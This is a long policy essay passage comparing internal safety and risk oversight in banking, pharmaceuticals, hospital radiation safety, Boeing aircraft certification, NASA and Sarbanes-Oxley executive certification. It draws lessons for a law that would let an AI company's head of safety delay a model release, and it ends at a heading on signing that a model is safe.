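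Loan officers sometimes changed the figures they entered to avoid a review. Berg could see their original entries, and the effect was only slightly smaller when he used those. The effect was also about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which makes it less likely that risk managers succeeded just because they knew more. He attributed the result to the opposite incentives of loan officers and risk managers.

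Risk managers approved about 80 percent of the applications that reached them, so they didn't reduce defaults by rejecting nearly everything. Berg's rough calculation implies that 10 to 15 percent of the rejected loans would have defaulted within two years, depending on whether one assumes that a third or a fifth of applications failed the review. The bank earned a margin of about 1 percentage point a year, so it would very probably have lost money on these loans. Risk managers may also have deterred employees from proposing some bad loans in the first place. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, but the people preparing the case knew that someone would attack it.

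The economist Robert DeYoung pointed out in his comments on Berg's paper (2014) that the bank extended the requirement during a downturn, when mortgage defaults were very high. In good years, fewer borrowers default and each refusal is more likely to turn away a sound customer, so the same reviews might cost more than they save. DeYoung also asked how the change affected the bank's earnings, growth and loan officer turnover, which the data on defaults couldn't show.

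### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may arise because a CRO can have the title without much power. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the CRO's pay and rank, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted titles. Both could be right if a powerful CRO restrains a bank and the title alone does nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit and compliance officers with bank-wide duties as CROs, so by 2008 every bank in the later version of their sample had one. Differences in the index that year must therefore have come from the CRO's standing and from the board.

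Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), which found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns during the crisis, while having a risk committee made no difference. But Dodd-Frank requires the CRO to report directly to the risk committee, and the banks that had to comply didn't become measurably safer. If CROs need power to make banks safer, a reporting line probably doesn't give them enough.

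Another possible explanation is that these arrangements work only when a bank wants them. If so, the law can't produce the benefit by imposing them on unwilling banks. Berg's bank chose its own rule, and Stulz and colleagues found benefits only among voluntary committees. However, the evidence on voluntary adoption is mixed. Pernell's banks appointed CROs before any law required it, though under pressure from regulators, and Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that the committees financial firms formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

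The banks that had to comply may also have had the least to gain. Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee is most useful at a large, complex bank, where ordinary accounts don't reveal the risks, and that a simpler bank that mostly makes loans can manage without one. Many of the complex banks already had committees before 2010, so the law mainly changed the others. We can't use the lack of a measured effect at those banks to predict what would happen if the law forced a complex, reckless bank to appoint a strong CRO.

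The contrast between general oversight and decisions on individual loans seems more important to me than either of these, but the evidence for it comes from a single bank.

 

The risk managers Berg studied had the final say on each application, whereas a CRO can usually only advise. Berg could also observe thousands of decisions and their results, while in the other studies the influence of one executive or committee had to show up in a whole bank's share price and accounts. Some of the difference in findings is therefore statistical, because a study of 94 banks could miss the effect of a CRO who prevents a few bad decisions a year.

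The effect of risk staff also depends on whose losses they are trying to prevent. A bank's shareholders prefer more risk than is good for the public, because deposit insurance and government rescues cover part of the losses if the bank fails. Wishnick argues that the Fed never gave risk committees an explicit duty to protect the public from such failures or tied their members' pay to that goal. A committee that serves shareholders well may therefore let the bank take more risk, since better measurement gives the board more confidence. Berg's bank kept its mortgages instead of selling them to investors, so it bore the losses from defaults, and its risk managers could protect the bank by being cautious. But a CRO who worries about a wider financial crisis may have to argue against the bank's interest.

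### MF Global and Silicon Valley Bank

Averages are little help in understanding what happens when a risk officer and a chief executive disagree. The two disagreed about European government bonds at MF Global, a New York futures broker that wasn't a bank and didn't fall under the Fed's rules. In 2010 its new chief executive, Jon Corzine, began buying the bonds of countries such as Italy and Spain with borrowed money. The firm would profit if the governments repaid their debts, but until then its lenders could demand more cash whenever they lost confidence in the bonds.

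Michael Roseman, MF Global's CRO, told a congressional subcommittee in February 2012 that he had warned management and the board about these trades as they grew. Others in the firm had dismissed his scenarios as implausible, and the board had approved a higher limit. Early in 2011 the firm replaced him with Michael Stockman, who reported to the chief operating officer. By October the bonds totaled about $6.3 billion, lenders and trading partners were demanding cash, and MF Global went bankrupt. More than $1 billion of its customers' money was missing, though they eventually got it back.

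The sequence of events doesn't prove that Roseman lost his job because he objected, but it does show the limits of access to the board. He used his access, the directors overrode his warning, and nothing prevented the firm from replacing him. He would have needed stop authority to halt the trades and protection from dismissal to keep that authority. Better information alone wouldn't have been enough at Lehman Brothers either. Its leaders disregarded signs of excessive risk from their own risk-management systems, according to the bankruptcy examiner whom Wishnick quotes, and raised the firm's overall risk limit several times as it approached insolvency in 2008.

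Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer (CRO) for much of 2022. Laura Izurieta left the role in April, and the bank didn't fill it until around the end of the year. The Fed's rule requires a bank of this size to appoint a CRO but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. Meanwhile, rising interest rates were reducing the value of the long-term bonds the bank had bought with deposits. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

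The bank bought most of those bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO, so the vacancy doesn't explain those purchases. It had also exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk at times since 2017. Wishnick reports that its risk committee, which Dodd-Frank required, tolerated breaches of important internal controls and approved transactions that increased the danger. The vacancy may have mattered more in spring 2022, when a CRO would have been the obvious person to object to a change in the bank's risk model. The bank dealt with a breach of its limits by changing the model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

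A direct mandate might have helped whether or not anyone objected. The Fed's review of the failure estimated that the stricter liquidity rules in force before 2019 would have required the bank to hold more cash and easily sold assets than it did.

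## What happens when the law requires an insider's approval before anything goes ahead?

MF Global's risk officer could warn the board about the firm's bond trades but had no power to stop them. Some laws give an employee that power. In the European Union, no batch of medicine can go on sale until a registered professional has certified it. American hospitals must let a radiation safety officer halt unsafe work, and Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the government's behalf. NASA set up something similar under its internal rules after it lost the space shuttle Columbia. These are the closest precedents for a law that lets a head of safety delay the launch of an AI model, and some have worked better than others.

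### A signature for every batch of medicine

The EU's main law on medicines for people, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), requires a Qualified Person to approve each batch before it goes on sale. This is a scientist, often a pharmacist or chemist, employed or contracted by the manufacturer. The Qualified Person must certify in a register that the factory made and checked the batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation, which sets out the approved ingredients, process and tests. The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years.

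Under *Directive 2001/83/EC*, a manufacturer can't hold a licence without the services of at least one Qualified Person. The national regulator must register or approve that person, as PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains.

Because every batch needs a signature, the Qualified Person can hold up a batch by not signing, and the chief executive can't sign instead. But managers may be able to ask a different Qualified Person, since a large manufacturer usually has several. In the earlier example of the AI company, an independent safety officer approved 20 percent of dangerous releases. If managers could turn to a second officer whenever the first refused, and the two judged independently, 36 percent would get through. With a third officer, it would be 49 percent.

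The directive doesn't protect Qualified Persons from dismissal, but it requires member states to enforce the duties of the role through administrative measures or a professional code. Member states may also suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Employees who could lose the right to practise by signing have a good reason to give for refusing when a manager presses them to release a batch. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2015), a British code, also requires Qualified Persons to decline to act on types of product they lack the experience to judge.

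Qualified Persons also have a fairly definite standard to appeal to, such as whether a tablet contains the approved amount of the active ingredient. They still have to use some judgement, because the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the EU guideline on certification, lets them consider certifying a batch after an unexpected production problem if the product still meets its registered specifications.

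A refused batch never leaves the factory and the public seldom hears about it, so it is hard to know how often Qualified Persons refuse or give way. Cases where the standard missed a danger are easier to find. In July 2018 regulators across Europe recalled tablets containing valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure. A Chinese supplier had changed its process in 2012, and the new process produced NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer. The law had required a Qualified Person to certify each batch, but the approved tests didn't cover NDMA. When a batch fails its specification, the Qualified Person's refusal is hard to argue with, but they have little reason to look for dangers the specification leaves out.

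### The power to stop radiation work

In an American hospital, treatment with radioactive material continues unless the radiation safety officer vetoes it. Management appoints the officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for the radiation protection programme, according to the text of the rule on the legal website LegalFix. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* also requires the hospital to keep a copy of the officer's authority and duties, which makes it harder for management to dispute later what the officer could do. FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography* sets out a parallel rule for companies that use radiation to inspect welds and pipes, under which the officer's duties include stopping operations when necessary.

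The hospital rule doesn't say what happens if management orders the work to continue. Such an order would probably breach the hospital's duty to give the officer enough authority, so the officer could report it to the regulator. Separate federal rules forbid hospitals from punishing employees for raising radiation safety concerns. A hospital must also get its licence amended before permanently replacing the officer, so it can't do this without the regulator knowing.

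These protections don't help if the officer has no time to look for problems. At a small hospital, the officer may be a doctor or physicist with other work to do, who would have to interrupt treatments given by close colleagues. The requirement to provide sufficient time addresses the lack of time, but it doesn't specify how many hours.

For years, nobody at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia used the power to stop a prostate cancer treatment that was going wrong. Between 2002 and 2008, its doctors implanted radioactive seeds in about 115 men, and federal inspectors later found serious dose errors in more than 90 of these cases. For over a year, a computer fault prevented staff from calculating the dose that patients had received, but the hospital kept doing implants. If each new implant had required a signature confirming the previous patient's dose, the fault would have halted the programme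 at once.

### Boeing employees who approve Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the manufacturer runs a unit whose members approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009, and it selects and pays the members. Under the previous system, engineers with delegated powers reported more directly to the FAA. A member who finds that a design doesn't meet the regulations can withhold approval, and the FAA can take back any decision.

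Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed conditions and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It could now move the stabiliser on the tail about four times as far each time it activated, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

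The FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing's unit, including the safety assessment of MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that several of the unit's engineers had known about this test, and found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA about it.

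Other people had too little information to object. The New York Times reported in 2019 that many of those who built, tested and approved MCAS hadn't fully understood the changes to it. Each worked on a small part of the aircraft, so an engineer could correctly approve one document without seeing that the whole system had become more dangerous. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft caused MCAS to push the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

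Pressure may explain some of the silence. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of responding unit members said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent said they were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But it suggests that many of the people who could withhold approval doubted they could safely report interference.

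Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for its unit. The Act also prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a member's work, whether by threats and harassment or by assigning duties that conflict with it. The FAA can impose fines for violations. Members must report interference, and the manufacturer must investigate.

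The Act also ordered an outside review, which was published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. By then the unit had more than 1,000 members, and Boeing had reorganised it so that they no longer reported to the managers whose designs they were approving. The panel concluded that this made retaliation harder but still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

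Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and promotion could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's approvals. Members told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they hadn't asked for. It would be hard to prove that any one of these changes was a punishment, so a ban on retaliation is hard to apply to them.

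The regulator could undermine a refusal too. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had agreed with Boeing to overrule a decision made by a unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. An engineer who had risked their career by withholding approval would learn that the FAA might not support the next refusal.

The protections also made some unit members and other engineers reluctant to discuss whether a design met the regulations, because a heated conversation might count as interference. Designers therefore risked losing advice at the stage when changes are cheapest. The panel couldn't determine whether the benefits of the protections outweighed this drawback, because Boeing hadn't measured how well they worked.

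In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), according to the agency's web page for the report. A year later it proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft didn't comply. The case is evidence that members do refuse and that the FAA will act on interference. But the proposed fine also covered hundreds of quality-control failures and was far less than the price of one airliner, so it would do little to deter a company that considers only the money.

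The FAA has kept the system. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years and let the company resume issuing the final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken that task away from Boeing after the crashes and later production problems. FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which would also let the FAA compare the two.

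### NASA after Columbia

Foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the crew was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. It recommended an independent authority over technical standards, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

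NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and for the health of crews. Programme managers answer for the budget and the launch date, while the technical authorities decide whether a programme may depart from a technical standard. A programme also needs their agreement to the risks it takes with a crew's safety. Anyone on a team who disagrees with an important decision can file a formal dissent. The employee and the manager write down the facts and their positions, and the dispute goes up level by level, if necessary to NASA's administrator, who can override the objection. For flights with a crew, officials present and reconcile these dissents at the flight readiness review, according to NASA (2024).

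Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, tested these arrangements. Thrusters failed on its flights without a crew in 2019 and 2022. NASA still accepted the risk for a flight with two astronauts in June 2024 "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the agency's later investigation, which The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it couldn't move forward to dock. Controllers recovered four of them.

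NASA and Boeing debated for the rest of the summer whether the astronauts should come home in the same capsule. On 24 August NASA decided to bring it back empty. All the organisations that voted agreed, including the three technical authorities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024). NASA said the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its safety requirements for human spaceflight. Starliner landed safely, but a thruster on the crew module failed on the way down, and losing one more would have killed anyone on board.

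This looked like a success for the system that NASA had built after Columbia. NASA's outside safety advisers commended how the agency had handled the mission, according to Tribou, in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, denied that the meetings had involved yelling and screaming. He called them tense technical discussions, in remarks that appear in The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*

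NASA published its investigation in February 2026, and the 66 people interviewed for it gave a different account. One said, "There was yelling in meetings." Another described arguing for an unpopular position as "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) mentions safety engineers "being berated on muted mics". Some staff believed they had to show the capsule was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that the Columbia board had criticised two decades earlier. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* adds that people had their questions dismissed as too detailed or out of scope, and suspected others of filtering the data.

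Meetings like these still ended in a unanimous and cautious decision, partly because no one can formally dissent until there is a decision to oppose. The Space Review reported that in mid-August, officials answered rumours of dissents by saying there was no consensus yet and so nothing to oppose. The pressure came before the decision, when people were choosing which data to show and whether to speak at all. Anyone who judged the system by its final vote or the number of formal dissents would have missed this. The interviews are also imperfect evidence, because people were recalling a bitter dispute after they knew how it had ended.

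NASA also had an alternative in August. The astronauts could wait for a seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, so caution meant a delay of several months and some embarrassment. Before the June launch, the pressure was to fly. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's administrator counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. Witnesses commonly believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. The technical authorities had separate budgets, but they worked for an agency that wanted a second way to reach the station and so had a stake in their decision.

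NASA didn't declare a mishap afterwards, although the cost was about a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category. Isaacman attributed this partly to concern for Starliner's reputation, and wrote that the programme at first investigated itself. In *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, NASA's inspector general found that the agency took 21 months to classify the event, and blamed ambiguous rules for the delay. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the safety advisers concluded that the failure to declare a mishap had also left staff confused about who had the authority to decide.

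The advisers want NASA to require a prompt declaration whenever something endangers a crew or spacecraft. This direct mandate would strengthen insiders, because a safety engineer could point to the rule instead of having to persuade a manager to damage the programme's reputation. NASA doesn't plan to put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

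### What makes a refusal hold

The power to refuse seems most secure when it applies to one clearly defined thing. A Qualified Person certifies a numbered batch, and NASA's officials voted on whether two people would board a particular capsule. By contrast, Boeing's engineers approved hundreds of separate documents, so they could miss a change that was dangerous only in combination with others. The radiation safety officer oversees work that never stops, so there is no natural point at which somebody has to approve it.

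A professional standard also helps, because the person who refuses can cite more than their own opinion. Boeing's engineers had detailed regulations to cite, but some still felt pressured to sign. They depended on Boeing for their pay, and an engineer who specialises in large airliners can't move to another American manufacturer because there isn't one. A Qualified Person can use the same qualification at another drug company, and has reason to fear the regulator as well as the employer.

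We can't tell from these cases how much each of these features matters, because the cases also differ in how much a refusal costs the company. Rejecting one batch of tablets is a routine expense for a drug maker, as rejecting one mortgage was for the bank that Berg studied. Refusing to approve the 737 MAX would have delayed a product that much of Boeing's revenue depended on. Qualified Persons might be no braver or better protected than Boeing's engineers, and just face less pressure over each decision. An AI company's flagship model is more like the 737 MAX than a batch of tablets, so a required signature may be less dependable there than the drug industry's experience suggests.

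If the law tied the signature to a particular version of a model, a head of safety at an AI company would at least know exactly what they were approving. OpenAI already has a committee that can delay a release. It is harder to set the standard for approval. In the Monday launch example, the safety team has an odd result that it can't explain, which is more like Starliner's thrusters than a tablet with too little of its active ingredient. If the law required the head of safety to certify only that the model had passed a list of tests, the odd result would not be grounds for refusing, as with the valsartan tablets. NASA's engineers couldn't predict when the thrusters would fail, and under the agency's requirements that uncertainty was enough to keep the astronauts off the capsule. A law could likewise forbid the head of safety from signing while a serious test result remains unexplained, and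 leave it to the product team to find the explanation.

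## Does making executives sign for their accounts give honest staff more weight?

A head of safety who signs for a model takes personal responsibility for a statement that may turn out to be false. Executives of companies listed in the United States have signed for their accounts since 2002. Enron, WorldCom and several other large companies had just collapsed or nearly collapsed after reporting profits they hadn't made. In June of that year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July, required executives of all listed companies to sign for their accounts. It also made management assess the internal controls that keep a company's records accurate, tightened the rules for auditors and protected whistleblowers.

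The Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign, but not the accountants who prepare the figures. Any extra weight it gives honest accountants would come from their bosses' fear of signing without their agreement.

### What the executives swear

Section 302 covers every annual and quarterly report. Under the U.S. Code (2010), both executives certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts "fairly present" the company's finances. They also certify that they have evaluated the internal controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in them and about any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in those controls.

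The rule that put this into effect, the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), doesn't let executives change the wording of the certification, so a finance chief with doubts can't add a caveat. The SEC also said that a fair presentation requires more than following accounting rules, since accounts that comply with them can still mislead. But it acknowledged that executives could already be liable for false statements in these reports. The new requirement mainly made it harder for them to claim that someone else was responsible for the accounts.

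Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the same two executives state that the report fully complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. The statement omits the words "to my knowledge", but prosecutors must still prove that the executive knew the report fell short. The maximum penalty is then a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison. It rises to $5 million and 20 years if the executive also acted willfully, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*.

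The SEC can bring a civil case under section 302 with less proof, because the section covers negligent certifications as well as deliberate ones. Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg explain this in *Unflexed Muscle*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their own study. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, thought the section implied liability without any fault.

Executives can lose money under section 304 even if they did nothing wrong. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, both executives must repay a year's bonuses, share-based pay and profits from selling the company's shares. A federal appeals court agreed with the SEC that the misconduct can be the company's rather than the executive's own (McLaughlin, 2016). An innocent chief executive therefore has a financial reason to want to hear from a worried accountant.

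### When a controller refuses to sign

The chief executive of a company with fifty subsidiaries can't check every invoice. Many companies therefore ask lower-level managers to sign sub-certifications, which state that the figures from their part of the business are right. Lynn (2022) points out in *One More Anniversary* that neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require these.

Suppose a division's controller, who runs its accounting department, refuses to sign because the division has recorded $40 million of sales that customers never agreed to. Before the refusal, a finance chief who didn't know about those sales could honestly certify the accounts. Now the finance chief can correct the figures, investigate and conclude that the controller is wrong, or sign anyway. Signing anyway is dangerous because the refusal is evidence of what the finance chief knew. If an investigation confirms that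 managers invented the sales, section 302 probably requires the finance chief to tell the auditors and the audit committee. The company also has to file its report by a fixed date, so managers can't let the argument drag on until the controller gives up.

Lynn advises companies to plan for what they will do if someone refuses to sign. But the controller's leverage comes from a procedure the company chose and can change. Managers could ask the controller's deputy to sign instead, or reword the statement so that it no longer covers the disputed sales. The controller also can't cite the risk of personal liability under section 302, because according to Zito such liability doesn't extend to employees who sign sub-certifications. A Qualified Person who refuses to certify a batch of medicine has a stronger excuse than the controller.

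Sub-certifications also protect executives, because a prosecutor will find it harder to prove that a chief executive knew the accounts were false if every subordinate had certified in writing that they were true. Lynn notes that more specific statements protect executives better. Such statements should also make it harder for a subordinate to sign something false without noticing. A sub-certification can therefore strengthen the position of a controller who refuses to sign, but it can also protect the chief executive if the controller gives in.

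### HealthSouth's accountants and Richard Scrushy

The new law had its first big criminal test at HealthSouth, an Alabama operator of rehabilitation clinics that had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* describes how a group of executives and accountants met each quarter to work out how much they had to invent to reach the company's forecasts.

On 14 August 2002, two weeks after the Act became law, HealthSouth's finance chief Weston Smith and others knowingly filed a false certification, according to charges the Department of Justice brought in 2003. Smith left that post the same month. The Observer's *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics* (2014) reports that he later said the Act was one of his main reasons for refusing to continue the fraud and leaving the company. Lawyers for Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's founder and chief executive,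 said that lower-level employees had also balked in mid-2002.

This is some evidence that the law made staff who had gone along with a fraud for years more willing to resist it, but it comes from people with something to gain. Smith was explaining his own part in a crime, and Scrushy's lawyers wanted the jury to believe that subordinates had run the fraud. If the charges were right, having to sign also didn't stop Smith from going along with the fraud the first time.

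Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five former finance chiefs testified that he was involved, but his lawyers said the five had hidden the fraud from him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Only one count concerned certification, and the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) explains that jurors who had rejected the main fraud charges were unlikely to convict him on it. The law professor John Coffee blamed the acquittal on the decision to hold the trial in Scrushy's home town, where he was a well-known philanthropist. In 2009 a judge in a civil case held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

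The acquittal is therefore weak evidence that the certification rule was defective. It does show how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew when the people who prepared the figures are also guilty. Fifteen other HealthSouth executives pleaded guilty. One defence lawyer told the newspaper that lower-level executives might now hesitate to cooperate with prosecutors, because they too might hope for an acquittal.

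### Why finance chiefs give in

HealthSouth's finance chiefs may have been fairly typical. *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2010) compared companies that had manipulated their accounts with similar companies that apparently hadn't, using cases disclosed between 1982 and 2005. Chief executives at the manipulating companies had more power and more to gain from a rising share price than those at the other companies, but finance chiefs had no more to gain. Finance chiefs had also left the manipulating companies more often in the three years before the manipulation.

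Feng and her co-authors concluded that finance chiefs usually yield to pressure, and that those who refuse may lose their jobs. The departures fit this explanation, but some finance chiefs may have left because they saw that the company was in trouble. Most of the study period was also before the Act, so the study can't show whether certification has made it easier to refuse.

The finance chiefs in these cases already faced substantial legal costs and went along anyway, which is a reason to doubt that harsher penalties are enough. Feng and colleagues suggested giving boards or audit committees more say in judging, hiring and keeping finance chiefs. In the Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?*, a co-author said that some companies have the finance chief report directly to the audit committee, but that this is difficult in practice.

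Executives are unlikely to be penalized for a false certification. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, found that the SEC almost never enforces the certification rule against executives of large companies in the S&P 500, and that most of its targets ran small companies. From 2020 to 2024, it brought fewer than two dozen actions against executives under the rule, compared with 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year alone. In more than twenty years, it had never brought a case based only on a negligent certification, and it had apparently brought just one based only on a deliberately false one.

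The SEC usually adds a certification charge to a case that already alleges fraud, so it is finding false certifications and treating them as a side issue. That makes deterrence a less likely explanation for the low number of cases. The penalty, F in the earlier inequality, is enormous on paper, but q, the chance of paying it, is tiny unless the SEC can also prove fraud. A controller who warns a finance chief about a careless error therefore can't use the penalty as much of a threat.

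### Did the accounts become more honest?

Researchers have tried to measure whether investors valued the signatures, mostly by studying share prices around the SEC's order of June 2002. The order applied to companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, most of which had to certify by 14 August.

Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, measured how much the shares of 40 banking companies covered by the order rose beyond what the market for bank shares would predict. On the day a company certified, the average extra gain was only 0.2 to 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. But shares in the other banks had also risen on 31 July, when the first two certified, perhaps because investors now expected the rest to follow. Adding that day's gains brought the total to between 0.85 and 1 percent. The 25 next-largest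 banking companies, which didn't have to certify, had no such gain.

Hirtle attributed the gains to outsiders learning something from the signatures, because banks are hard to assess from outside. The gains tended to be larger at banks whose assets were harder to judge, which supports this explanation. However, much of the effect depends on one day's trading in a small group of companies.

Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem looked at all 688 companies with the August deadline and found no significant change in share prices, whether or not the companies certified. According to Hirtle, more than 95 percent certified on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or had well-known accounting problems. Haslem told Yeager in *FSU researcher* that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

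Griffin (2003) objected that this study compared companies that had certified with companies that would certify later, so it could easily have missed an effect on both groups. He and David Lont found that share prices moved more than usual, in either direction, around the order, the passage of the Act and the first certifications. Griffin attributed this to uncertainty about what the new rules would cost, so the larger movements don't show that investors trusted the accounts more.

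Share prices measure honesty only indirectly. A company that only just meets its earnings forecast quarter after quarter may be adjusting its figures to do so. Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that companies were less likely to just meet or beat forecasts after sections 302 and 906 took effect, in every quarter but the first. This suggests that executives became more careful about the quarterly figures they had to sign for.

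They may also have changed how they reached their targets. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, a paper that The Accounting Review published the following year, used data on 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. It examined accruals, which are the difference between a company's reported earnings and the cash its operations bring in. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but they depend on estimates, such as how many customers won't pay. For each industry and year, the study predicted a company's normal accruals from its size, its change in revenue and its property and equipment:

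unexplained accruals = actual accruals − predicted accruals.

Large unexplained accruals in either direction suggest that managers have been choosing estimates to suit themselves. Such accruals rose until 2002 and then fell significantly. The study also looked for manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. It measured unusual levels of cash flow, production costs and optional spending over the same period, and found that this kind of manipulation increased after the Act.

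If companies did switch methods, controllers could not use certification to stop them. A company that cancels a useful research project to meet its forecast really has spent less, so its accounts are accurate and nobody has grounds to refuse to sign. In an earlier survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80 percent of managers said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Finance chiefs in a later survey believed that one company in five deliberately misrepresents its earnings in any given year while staying within accounting rules. Goizueta Business School's *CFOs & earnings misrepresentation* lists raising the share price and meeting earnings targets among the motives for this misrepresentation.

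The evidence for a switch from accrual to real earnings management has since become less certain. In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on research design choices. They also found that companies tended less to substitute one method for the other after the Act.

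### One signature among many reforms

Even if accounts became more honest, the signature may not be the reason. All listed companies had to start certifying at almost the same time, so after August 2002 researchers had no similar companies without signatures to compare them with. Auditors were also facing new rules, prosecutors were charging famous executives, and managers had just watched Enron and WorldCom fail. Cohen and colleagues say their data can't separate the effects of the Act from those of the publicity and prosecutions around it.

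Section 404 is easier to study because it didn't apply fully to every company. It requires management to assess the company's internal controls and an outside auditor to review them. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands were temporarily exempt, and Congress later made their exemption from the outside review permanent. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, used this threshold to study 410 companies that corrected their accounts between 1997 and 2006. After the Act, exempt companies became 45 percent more likely to replace their chief executive following a correction, while companies that had to comply became 26 percent less likely.

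Pozner and her co-authors argued that obeying a strict law made companies look respectable, so their boards felt less pressure to dismiss anyone. If so, this was a form of symbolic compliance, in which the new procedures protected the person they were supposed to hold to account. The researchers found no such difference for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts but whose dismissal attracts less attention. Companies with better controls may also have had less serious errors to correct, and so less reason to dismiss the chief executive. Executives in both groups of companies had to sign under section 302, so the study measures what section 404 added, not the effect of the signature.

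None of this research includes an observed case of a controller refusing to sign, or a comparison of companies with and without sub-certifications. The case that certification gives honest staff more weight therefore depends mainly on the logic of the law and on a few accounts like Smith's.

### Signing that an AI model is safe

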